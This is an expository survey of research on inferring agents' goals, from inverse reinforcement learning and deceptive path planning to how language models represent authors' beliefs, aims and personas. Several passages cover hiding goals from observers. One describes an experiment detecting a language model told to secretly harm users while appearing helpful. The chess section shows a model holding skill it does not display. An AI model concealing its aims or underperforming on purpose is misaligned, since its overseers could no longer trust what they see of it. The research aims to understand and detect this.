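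Khan and colleagues' method also infers what each driver believes about the other. At first it wrongly inferred that each driver thought the other was aiming for the middle of the road. Once one car began to change lanes, the method correctly inferred one of the two mistaken beliefs the drivers actually held. It only partly recovered the other, because that belief no longer affected anyone's driving after the cars had separated.

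In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study an observer who can pay agents that are still learning how to play. The observer keeps adjusting the payments to make an agent's total reward as low as possible, while the agent tries to raise it. On average, the payments come to cancel the differences in how much the agent itself values each action, so the observer can infer those differences from the payments. Estimating them ten times as precisely takes about a hundred times as many rounds. Simply raising the payment for one action until the agent switches doesn't work, because a learning agent may still be reacting to earlier payments.

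A learner that cannot intervene can still allow for imperfect play. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, fit rewards in zero-sum games by playing the demonstrators' imperfect strategies against equilibrium strategies. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, add up how much each player could gain by changing strategy alone, and choose rewards that make this total small. In simulated competition between firms, their estimates stayed accurate with noisy and inconsistent data, while an earlier approach produced degenerate estimates.

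### Actors who know that someone is watching

An actor who wants an observer to learn the goal may behave differently from one who is just pursuing it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues) reports two experiments in which people changed their behaviour when teaching a task, in ways that a Bayesian model of teaching predicted. Standard IRL algorithms also learned better from these demonstrations than from ordinary performance.

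A left-seeker who is teaching might turn left at every fork. A learner that mistakes this teaching for ordinary walking will identify the correct goal but overestimate the strength of the preference, because the noisy-choice formula fits an unbroken run of left turns best when the preference is infinitely strong.

Drivers also signal to one another in ordinary traffic. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) applies multi-agent IRL to recorded highway driving and includes rewards for communication, so a movement can be explained as a signal and not only as an attempt to reach a position.

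In deceptive planning, the actor usually uses goal recognition to predict what an observer will infer from each step, and chooses a route that hides the goal. In one common kind of goal recognition, the observer calculates for each candidate goal how much longer the actor's route would be than the shortest route, and considers the goal more probable if the difference is small.

Suppose a forager who cannot move diagonally is heading for a berry bush three squares west and six squares north. A well lies three squares east and six squares north. The observer starts by considering both goals equally likely and makes each goal's probability proportional to exp(−excess).

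| Route to the berries | Observer's probability for the berries | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| West first | 0.88 after one step, then higher | 9 |
| North first | 0.50 for six steps, then 0.88 or higher | 9 |
| One step east, then north | 0.12 for seven steps, 0.50 for one, then 0.88 or higher | 11 |

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) treats revealing and hiding a goal as two versions of one planning problem. Of three routes, the first reveals the goal, the second hides it without adding steps, and the third adds two steps but makes the observer expect the wrong destination.

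*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes Masters and Sardina's definition, under which a step is deceptive if the real goal is no more probable than some other goal. Every path has a last deceptive point, after which the actor should head straight for the real goal. On the second and third routes, this point is three steps from the bush.

Deception can also distort what a learner infers from a completed trip. The third route ends at the berries, which reveals the destination, but a learner using single-actor IRL must still account for the detour and could infer that the forager likes the eastern path.

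These calculations assume a naive observer. If the forager always starts with a step away from its goal, an observer who learns this habit can identify the goal from the first step. If the forager steps east half the time whatever its destination, that step gives no information about the goal. Interpreting the step therefore requires a model of what the actor expects the observer to think. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated encounters with an observer who learns. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) describes earlier methods as assuming a passive observer, and studies one who can interfere with the actor's surroundings.

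### A review written by the seller

A product review appears to inform other shoppers, but its author may be trying to sell the product. In an October 2019 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that managers at the cosmetics company Sunday Riley Skincare, including its founder, had used fake accounts to review its products on the retailer Sephora's website and had asked employees to do the same. According to the FTC, after Sephora removed some of the reviews, the company obtained a virtual private network, which hides a user's internet address.

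Suppose sellers write 10% of enthusiastic reviews and imitate customers so well that any given text is as likely in a seller's review as in a customer's. Reading a review, however long, then leaves the probability that a seller wrote it at 10%. If the review also came from the company's internet address, which is 100 times as likely for a seller's review as for a customer's, the probability rises to 92%. A language model trained only on the text of the reviews would not have this evidence.

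An internet address helps to show who wrote a review, but not why. An employee might sincerely like a cream and want to recommend it. Purchase records would not show the reviewer's motive either, since employees can buy the product too.

Instructions to the reviewers are better evidence of the aim. PYMNTS's *FTC Settles With Sunday Riley Over Fake Sephora Reviews* quotes an email in which Riley told staff to each create three accounts under different identities. She also asked them to "dislike" negative reviews until Sephora removed them, and added, "This directly translates into sales!!"

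The settlement did not require the company to admit to posting fake reviews. The company had earlier said that it encouraged people to post positive reviews "consistent with their experiences", partly to counter negative reviews from competitors (Fortune, 2019). Honest enthusiasm could explain employees' reviews from an office computer, but not the instructions to use false identities and vote down critical reviews.

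## How a text predictor infers who is writing

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents. The people who wrote them wanted many different things, but the model receives only their text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that this task still rewards a model for inferring what kind of author it is reading. Authors disagree with one another, but a single document usually has one author with fairly consistent beliefs and aims. The start of a document is therefore evidence about its author, which helps the model predict the rest.

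Suppose a text begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, so common knowledge about vegetables is a poor guide to the next sentence. A model will predict that sentence better if it has learned what else such an author probably believes.

Andreas claims that language models sometimes form rough, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the text a model generates much as an author's own beliefs and aims would affect their writing.

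Both claims concern the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each point in a text. Researchers test the first claim with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the author from the hidden state. They test the second by changing the hidden state and observing the output.

### A toy encyclopedia

Andreas demonstrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, including any contradictions. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small recurrent network on them, without any information about the authors.

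If the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, a model that didn't use the earlier statements in an article would mix the sets in 99.8% of the articles it generated. But of the articles the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with type B, and the other 36% only with type O. These shares are close to the equal thirds in the training data.

A probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles. If each statement is one token, this is about as accurate as any method could be. A type O author picks five statements in a row from the same set one time in 16, and those articles look the same as a type A or type B author's. Even the best method would misclassify them, so accuracy can't exceed 97.9%.

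To test the second claim, Andreas started the network from the average hidden state of type A articles. It then produced type A text 89% of the time and type O text otherwise, although it had not been trained to imitate a chosen author. Andreas concludes that the right hidden state can make the network write like an author with consistent beliefs, though the network is not itself such an author.

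The authors in this encyclopedia differ only in what they believe. They have no aims beyond listing their beliefs, so the experiment supports the argument about beliefs more directly than the argument about goals.

### Pretraining as a mixture model

Andreas describes the encyclopedia as a mixture model, so it has the same structure as the methods that sort trajectories by goal:

| Mixture IRL | Pretraining |
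|---|---|
| Trajectory | Document |
| Actor's goal | Author's aim |
| Policy for each goal | Next-token predictions for each kind of author |
| Posterior probability of each goal | Information about the author in the hidden state |

Pretraining only partly resembles mixture IRL, because it produces no explicit reward function. Mixture IRL produces one for each goal, while a language model learns something closer to a policy, which describes how a certain kind of author writes. A learner with a reward function could look for a better way to achieve the author's aim or plan for circumstances the author never faced. A text predictor has no such function to optimize, and it is trained to reproduce an author's mistakes along with everything else.

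Pretraining also gives a model no reason to separate aims from other things that affect a text. Andreas uses a standard model of agency in which an author's beliefs *B* and desires *D* lead to an intention *I*, which leads to an utterance *U*:

(*B*, *D*) ~ *P*(*B*, *D*), then *I* ~ *P*(*I* | *B*, *D*), then *U* ~ *P*(*U* | *I*)

The training data contains only *U*. A happy customer and a seller posting a fake review both intend to praise the product, so a model that represents only this intention can predict both reviews. Style and topic also help prediction. A hidden state that encoded only "formal medical writing" would predict much of what a doctor writes for patients without representing the doctor's wish to inform them.

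Andreas acknowledges that pretraining, like other learning without labels, can learn the wrong hidden variables. Labelling a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might correct this. In research on learning grammar from text, even tens of labelled examples helped a great deal.

### Attitudes and truthfulness

Andreas also reviews evidence from models trained on real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was positive, and it predicted whether the rating was high or low with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at an extreme value made the network write positive or negative reviews. Andreas treats this as a representation of the author's intention to express an attitude, though the unit would not distinguish the happy customer from the seller, since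 both write positive reviews.

Another experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, while one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained facts about the test questions. Andreas attributes the change to the imagined author's desire to tell the truth. However, a professor also tends to have more accurate beliefs than a conspiracy theorist, so the experiment does not separate the effect of that desire from the effect of accurate beliefs.

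Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for such results in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They suggest that truthful authors tend to share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could use these features to represent a truthful persona, then apply that persona to topics where it has to choose between true and false claims.

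The first experiment tested whether a probe could predict if an answer would be truthful before the model wrote it, using only the hidden state after each TruthfulQA question. The probe did better than guessing, with an F1 score of about 65%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It may have relied on the question's style or on a false assumption in the question. It worked better on topics such as economics than on topics such as stereotypes.

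They then trained the model on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on factually unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia did not improve truthfulness. But superficial patterns may explain part of the gain, since "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of common misconceptions, as rated by human judges, truthful training raised the share only from 54% to 59%, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

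Joshi and colleagues also built an artificial world of arithmetic to test whether the model needs truthful authors to resemble one another. Each operation had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operation applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning (addition) and 1 under its false one (subtraction). Every equation began with a label identifying the agent that wrote it, so the model did not have to infer this.

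In one version, some agents used the true meaning of every operation at least 80% of the time, while others used it at most 20% of the time. A model trained on their equations extended this pattern to new agents. After seeing a new agent answer either truthfully or untruthfully on three operations, it predicted that the agent would do the same on the fourth.

In another version, each training agent was truthful about different operations. The model then predicted that even the most truthful new agent would be wrong about the fourth operation, because the most similar training agent was wrong about it. A model's predictions about an author in a new situation therefore depend on which traits went together in its training data. The same presumably applies to predictions about an author's aims.

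The model also seemed to compute both answers before choosing one. Whether or not the agent was truthful, probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79%. The corresponding probes for the answer to an unrelated operation never exceeded 48% and 26%. Joshi and colleagues caution that the features behind a truthful persona in real text may be superficial, so a model could group truthful authors without learning what truth is.

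### Skill in chess

Skill is easier to check than truthfulness because chess players have ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in written records of 16 million human games. The model received no ratings or explanation of the rules. Between turns 25 and 35, a probe on its hidden states distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on a network with random weights scored 69.3%, so only the difference is evidence of what the model learned.

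Karvonen also derived skill vectors, one of them by subtracting the average hidden state for weak players from the average for strong players. The table shows how often the model beat the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish when Karvonen added or subtracted one of these vectors.

| Start of the game | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
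| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that random opening moves look like the work of weak players, so the model continues as a weak player would. Adding the vector counteracts this inference.

In IRL terms, the model has inferred how reliably a player finds good moves, not what the player wants. Nearly all chess players share a goal, so the data contains little variation in goals to learn from. The model could easily treat someone losing on purpose as a weak player.

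*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a model that doesn't have to infer skill because it predicts human chess moves from a position and the players' rating bands. Researchers can therefore change the rating while keeping the position the same. The study collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicted a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ones.

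Jiao and colleagues first tested whether Maia-2 represents less about the position when it imitates weak players. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a certain piece. Average accuracy stayed close to 96% across all 11 rating bands, and a probe trained at one rating also worked at the others.

They then retrained only the output layer, which turns the final hidden state into move probabilities. They trained a separate version for each concept and tested each one on new positions. For players rated below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The hidden states for weak players therefore still contained most of the information needed to find the best move.

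In Maia-2, the rating affects every block before the output layer, and the original output layer is the same for all ratings, so this does not mean that the model normally adjusts for skill in that layer. When Jiao and colleagues amplified internal features related to the relevant concepts, the share of best moves also rose, to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

As in the arithmetic experiment, the model also represented an alternative that did not appear in its output. A model's imitation of one author is therefore poor evidence of what it could do when imitating another.

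### Hidden states as weighted sums

When many sources could have produced a text, the best predictor averages the sources' predictions, weighting each by the probability of that source given the text so far. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how closely small transformers approach this ideal. In one test, each sequence came from one of three families of random sources, and the model wasn't told which. After four tokens, the predictions of four-layer models were on average within about 0.005 bits of the ideal.

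They also tested a source outside the family used in training. They trained a model on pairs of independent sequences and then scrambled the symbols so that the pairs were no longer independent. An ideal predictor that still assumed independence would lose about 2.24 bits per token in the long run, compared with one that knew the source. The transformer lost 2.31 bits after 1,024 tokens. If a model has learned the wrong set of possible authors, more text from the same author may not correct its mistake.

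Such inferences also appear inside the network. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that transformers trained to predict tokens represent beliefs about the hidden state of the process that generates them. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give a simple formula for the case where each sequence comes from one of several fixed sources:

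*h* ≈ μ + Σ*ₖ* β*ₖ*θ*ₖ* + ν(*s*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, μ is its average at that point in the sequence, and ν(*s*) represents the current token *s*. Each source *k* has a task vector θ*ₖ*, which is the difference between the average hidden state after a long sequence from that source and the overall average. The weights β*ₖ* are never negative and add up to one. Yan and colleagues found that they approximately match the posterior:

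β*ₖ* ≈ *P*(source *k* | tokens so far)

If equal numbers of left-seekers and right-seekers walked the forks, their two task vectors would be equal and opposite. Before any turns, both weights would be 0.5 and the vectors would cancel out, which would represent uncertainty about the kind of walker, not a walker who wanted a compromise. After three left turns, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.05, and the weighted sum would be 0.9 times the left-seekers' vector.

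Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on dice with different biases, on linear equations with different coefficients, and on sequences in which each token depended on the previous one. With three sources of each kind, the weights closely followed the exact posterior. Changing the weights moved the model's predictions towards the corresponding mixture. For the dice, the KL divergence from that mixture was 0.03 with the change and 0.11 without it.

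They then looked for the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a pretrained language model with post-training. They built task vectors for three personas, gave the model statements by one of them, and ended the prompt with a cue for another statement. The weight on the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128.

This evidence is weaker than the dice evidence because nobody knows the exact posterior for the personas. Yan and colleagues also did not test whether changing these weights changes what Llama writes. Because the weights must add up to one, an author unlike any of the three personas would still receive a full set of weights, and only a poor fit between the weighted sum and the hidden state would reveal the mismatch.

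The formula covers sources that the model learned in training. When Yan and colleagues trained models on a much larger variety of sources, the models also learned to handle new ones, for example by estimating a new die's bias from its recent rolls. The models stored these estimates in a nearly separate part of the hidden state. A model trained on enough variety may therefore adapt to an unfamiliar author instead of choosing the nearest familiar one, at least if the new author differs from the training authors in the same ways they differ from one another.

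The structure broke down for sequences with a balanced string of 20 brackets hidden among random tokens. Predicting the next bracket can require information about any of the earlier ones. At some points, the source and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state. The model had stored the whole bracket history instead of settling on a stable vector for the source. The structure did not break down for sequences in which each token depended on up to ten previous tokens. Yan and colleagues leave open which kinds of natural data have the necessary structure. A long argument that keeps referring back to its early steps may lack it, as the bracket sequences do.

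### How quickly a persona takes over

Yan and colleagues borrowed their persona test from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, who studied how a model's answers change as evidence for a persona accumulates. Their formula for the log odds that the model will answer like the persona is

log odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α) + *am*

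where *N* is the number of examples in the prompt. The constant *b* gives the log odds before any examples, while γ and α determine how quickly the examples change them. The last term represents steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the hidden state. Its strength is *m*, and *a* measures its effect.

For the walkers, every left turn adds 1 to the log odds of the left goal, so the evidence grows in proportion to the number of turns. The formula allows evidence to accumulate more slowly in language models. If *b* is −4, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering, the model answers like the persona 12% of the time after four examples, 50% after 16 and 98% after 64. With steering that adds 2 to the log odds, the model reaches 50% after four examples instead of 16. In Bayesian terms, the examples supply evidence and steering changes the prior.

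Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five personas such as a psychopath and a moral nihilist. Each example in the prompt contained a statement and a yes-or-no answer to whether the model would say it, and every answer matched the persona. After fitting the four constants, they predicted the model's average answers at new steering strengths. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98.

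This shows that the model's answers change much as a Bayesian observer's would, but not that the network carries out the same calculation. The formula also considers only two possibilities, the persona and everything else. The personas themselves mix attitudes, beliefs and self-descriptions. Agreeing that life has no meaning, for example, expresses a belief but does not reveal what the person wants to achieve by writing.

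### Evidence about goals

The most direct evidence that prediction can lead a network to represent goals comes from experiments with simulated agents. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Some agents moved on a grid and others were four-legged robots. The data contained no rewards or goal labels, and the agents varied in skill.

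On the grid, a probe could read an agent's current subgoal from the network's hidden state, and its estimates became more confident as the agent's actions provided more evidence. Kobayashi and colleagues then used labels to train, for each subgoal, a small adjustment to the hidden state, leaving the network unchanged. Switching these adjustments on in the right order made the network complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that were absent from its training.

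The walls and locations varied between tasks, so repeating a fixed set of movements would not have worked. The hidden state must therefore have contained something closer to a destination than a memorized route. This is stronger evidence about goals than a probe alone could provide, but the tasks were unusually simple. The agents had a few possible subgoals, each tied to visible places, whereas an essay's author may have several aims and mention none of them.

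In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave models programming tasks with several steps and found an internal representation of the next step. When they copied it from a Python task into a C++ one, the model usually performed the same operation in C++. This is good evidence that models can represent a goal separately from the code that carries it out. But the models were following explicit instructions to do the tasks themselves, so they did not have to infer an unknown author's aim.

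*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested whether a model could detect a concealed aim. Amram told one language model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, then removed any answers that gave this away. A base model, which has had only pretraining, computed the probability of each remaining answer twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and once after a neutral description. Adding up the log ratios of these two probabilities over several answers is the same calculation as for a walker's turns.

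With 30 answers, the method scored the secretly harmful source higher than an ordinary one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking a model directly which source had written the answers worked no better than guessing. The base model therefore had information about the source that direct questions did not reveal.

However, the researcher had to supply both candidate descriptions, and the answers did not noticeably pursue the harmful aim. The method may have detected subtle effects of the secret instruction on style. In another of Amram's tests, a model told to love owls used "I" in 56% of its answers, compared with 4% for an ordinary model, although loving owls does not require using "I" more often.

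*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) controlled for wording more carefully. In its tests, someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either praise or criticism. The two versions of the message open differently but end with identical sentences. A probe on the hidden state identified what the person wanted with 99–100% accuracy, even for openings phrased in ways it had not been trained on. A classifier that used only the words scored 48%. The probe did about as well on two base models, so these models had learned to represent the difference without being trained as assistants.

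In a harder version, the message only hinted at the wish, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or would go in a portfolio. Across six models, the probe's accuracy was 87–95%, compared with 65% for the words alone. Messages about gifts also sound warmer than messages about portfolios, so Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. Its accuracy fell to 63–83%, which suggests that warmth explains some but not all of the result.

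This is evidence about a writer's aim, although Kwon chose the two possible aims and wrote most of the messages to express them. It also shows that a model can represent an aim without acting on it. One model gave unwanted feedback to about a third of people who wanted only praise. Steering its hidden state reduced this to 2%, but steering that strongly could make the model withhold criticism from people who had explicitly asked for it.

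## When the model's own output becomes evidence about the goal

A model that predicts an actor's behaviour can also act in the actor's place. It picks an action according to its predictions, adds that action to the record and predicts again. Language models generate text this way. The actor's own actions are evidence about their goal because the actor knew the goal when choosing them, but the model's actions add no evidence because the model picks them without access to the goal.

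### The prize and the frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. The data show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

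A model trained on this data correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and always find the prize. Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. In the data, the prize was in box 1 whenever the expert opened box 1, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, when the right probability is one half. It would have been just as certain after picking box 2.

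The model mistakes its own choice for the expert's, which Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. More data would not help, because the model already predicts the expert perfectly.

There are two ways to update the probability of a hidden fact θ, such as the prize's location, after an action *a* and an outcome *o*. The first treats the action as an observation:

*P*(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) × *P*(*a* | θ) × *P*(*o* | θ, *a*)

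The second treats it as an intervention:

*P*(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) × *P*(*o* | θ, *a*)

The do-operator, written do(*a*), means that something outside the usual process set the action. A barometer's needle normally indicates the weather, but not after someone has moved it by hand. The second formula therefore leaves out *P*(*a* | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would choose *a*. It keeps the outcome, so finding a frog in box 1 still shows that the prize is in box 2.

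### Stuck on the wrong arm

Outcomes do not always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator knows these numbers, but not which arm is best.

If the imitator treats its own pull of an arm as the expert's, the pull alone multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, rather than any one of the others, by 6 (0.6/0.1). A win multiplies those odds by 3, and a loss divides them by 3.

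| Result of the pull | Change in odds if the pull counts as evidence | Change in odds if only the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Win | × 18 | × 3 |
| Loss | × 2 | ÷ 3 |

With the first method, even one losing pull raises the arm's probability of being the best from 0.20 to 0.33, when that probability should fall to 0.08.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. When the imitator treated its pulls as observations, it settled on a wrong arm in two runs. In one of those, it pulled that arm 19 times and won only five times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms at first and chose the best one in at least four of the last five pulls of every run. Three runs only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic explains it.

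*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studied a similar machine over 2,000 pulls, varying the reliability of the expert and of the feedback. An imitator that counted its own pulls as the expert's either matched the expert in the long run or failed badly, and a small change in reliability could determine which. With the numbers above, the threshold is at about 86%, so an imitator stuck on a wrong arm eventually leaves it if the feedback is right 87% of the time, but not if it is right 85% of the time. An imitator that did not treat its own pulls as evidence matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information.

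The problem was milder when the expert was less reliable, because each pull then seemed to reveal less about the goal. Swamy and colleagues connect the effect to a known fault in self-driving systems, which sometimes just repeat their last steering or braking action.

### Voicing a character or guessing a wish

The same thing happens with authorship. Suppose a model has learned from equal numbers of left-seekers and right-seekers and now generates its own walk. It initially assigns each kind of walker a probability of 0.5 and picks the first turn at random. If its first three turns are all to the left, its posterior for a left-seeker rises to 0.95, the same as after watching a real walker turn left three times, even though it has received no outside evidence. In 41% of generated walks, the first three turns are all in the same direction.

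Whether this is a mistake depends on what the hidden variable stands for. If it stands only for the character the model is voicing, the model has committed to a character. Ortega and colleagues point out that the effect of an intervention depends on the order of causes. If someone placed the prize in whichever box the model had chosen, the choice would reveal where the prize was. Similarly, a story's opening lines help settle who its narrator is. Treating the model's output as an intervention would do harm in such cases. In the walker example, the model's posterior would stay at 0.5, so it would choose every turn at random and produce a walk unlike either kind of walker's.

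Now suppose the model is steering a cart for a passenger who wants to go either left or right. The passenger's wish existed before the model made its first turn, and the turns don't affect it. If the model counts its own three left turns as evidence, it wrongly reaches a posterior of 0.95 for left, which also weakens later corrections. Suppose the passenger then makes a remark five times as likely from someone who wants to go right. The probability of left should fall from 0.5 to 0.17, but the model's estimate falls only from 0.95 to 0.80, and the cart keeps going left.

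A single reply can involve both kinds of variable. If a model happens to begin a medical answer in technical language, it makes sense to continue in that style. But the model would be wrong to infer from its own style that the user is a doctor, even though the readers of technical medical writing in the training data were mostly doctors.

A model can also treat its own output as evidence about facts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the information to identify who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, people who named a paper's author usually knew who wrote it, so the model may treat its guess as evidence and base later output on it.

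Ortega and colleagues apply their second formula to text. If a user writes *x*₁, the model replies with *x*₂ and the user answers with *x*₃, then the posterior for what the user intends should be

*P*(θ | *x*₁, do(*x*₂), *x*₃) ∝ *P*(θ) × *P*(*x*₁ | θ) × *P*(*x*₃ | θ, *x*₁, *x*₂)

The reply is still needed as context, because "no, the other one" can't be understood without it, but it no longer counts as evidence in itself. The two methods give similar results when the user's messages make the intention clear, but can differ greatly when they are vague.

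### Correcting the learner's own actions

One remedy is to let the learner make its own choices during training while an expert shows what the right ones would have been. In the version Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the learner predicts the expert's action and then takes its own action, which goes into the record. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals the ideal action, and training makes that action more probable. In the box example, the expert would name box 2 half the time after the learner had picked box 1, so the learner would learn that its own picks are not evidence about the hidden fact.

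This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the learner does. A fixed set of recordings is not enough, because the rest of a recording no longer applies once the learner departs from it, and another recording that begins with the learner's action may come from an expert with a different goal.

Swamy and colleagues prove when such training works in the long run. The history must eventually reveal the hidden fact, and the expert must be able to recover from early mistakes. The learner's average shortfall is then at most

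(remaining error in imitating the expert) × (cost of recovering from one mistake)

so it disappears if the error does. For ordinary imitation from recordings, their bound instead adds up the errors from the whole run, and they show that in some problems early mistakes really do cost this much.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to run at a target speed that varied. The expert knew the target, while the learner could see only whether the robot was running too fast or too slow. Giving the learner its last five steps should have helped it work out the target. Instead, the extra history made performance worse with ordinary imitation, though not with DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the situations that the learner gets into. The results came from four training runs.

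Training a model on its own attempts can also help without an expert, if something shows whether each attempt succeeded. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings for ten switches never changed, but those for the other five did, and only the experts knew them. The model learned that the lock opens once someone has set those five switches, so it predicted success even when it had guessed their settings.

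They then trained the model further on its own games, with the failures marked. A measure of the gap between its predictions and the true results fell from 1.39 to 0.18, because the model stopped predicting unwarranted success. The share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, since the training could not supply the missing codes.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a mistake about who will act next. In a three-round game, a player picks a heart or a diamond each round. Three diamonds always win, while starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. If the training data come from random players, only a third of the winners started with a diamond, because most players who started that way later picked a heart and lost. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, as if a random player would take over after its first move.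 Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises the share of games it starts with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and eventually to nearly all.

### Sampling a goal and acting on it

A learner can also draw one possible goal at random from its current posterior, act as an expert with that goal would, and update the posterior using only the results. This is Thompson sampling, an established way to balance exploring with using what the learner already knows. Ortega and colleagues show that it follows from treating actions as interventions.

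*Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) uses demonstrations to estimate which goals are likely at the start. In one example, a teacher adapts lessons to each student's learning style, but the records leave out the style. The method uses the teacher's choices to estimate how common each style is. With a new student, it samples a style, teaches accordingly and adjusts its estimate based on how well the lesson went. Many distributions of styles can fit the same records, so one version of the method picks the least informative distribution that fits them.

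In simulated tests, including some with gambling machines, this method did better than imitation alone, trial and error alone, and earlier combinations of the two. It assumes that the new student comes from the same population, that the hidden factor stays fixed, and that the teacher follows the noisy-choice formula with a known degree of reliability. The learner also needs to receive rewards while it acts, because without them it could keep sampling goals but would never find out which one was right.

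### Learning from consequences alone

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for either an expert on call or a reward. Its example is human drivers who slow down because the forecast warned of ice. A car that imitates them without seeing the forecast could conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice.

Their method has two stages:

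- The learner explores without knowing the hidden fact. One network summarizes what has happened so far as a guess about that fact, and another uses the guess to predict what will happen next. The exploring learner's actions do not depend on the hidden fact, so the first network has to rely on their consequences, such as skidding.
- The trained network then estimates the hidden fact behind each expert recording, and a policy learns to imitate the expert given that estimate.

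When the car drives itself, it updates its guess from how the road responds and acts as an expert would under that guess.

Vuorio and colleagues tested this on the five-armed machine and on three control tasks, including a lunar lander whose engine controls were sometimes swapped. On the machine, the method closely matched the ideal policy that treats actions as interventions. On the control tasks, it clearly beat ordinary imitation on all three, matched DAgger on two and came close on the third, although DAgger could query the expert. GAIL, which can avoid self-delusion in theory, beat ordinary imitation only on the lander.

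The method assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone can be enough, but the proof requires recordings in which the expert tries every action in every situation infinitely often.

A more basic limit applies when the hidden variable is a goal. Ice changes how the car moves, whereas a driver's destination changes only what the driver does. If the road responds the same way whatever the destination, its response contains no information about where a passenger wants to go, so the correct posterior doesn't change until the passenger says something.

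### Influences the expert cannot see

Sometimes the expert is also missing information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes an airline whose pricing experts know about seasonal demand but not about short-term changes in operating costs, which also affect ticket prices. An imitator who sees only past prices could mistake a price increase caused by higher costs for part of the experts' strategy.

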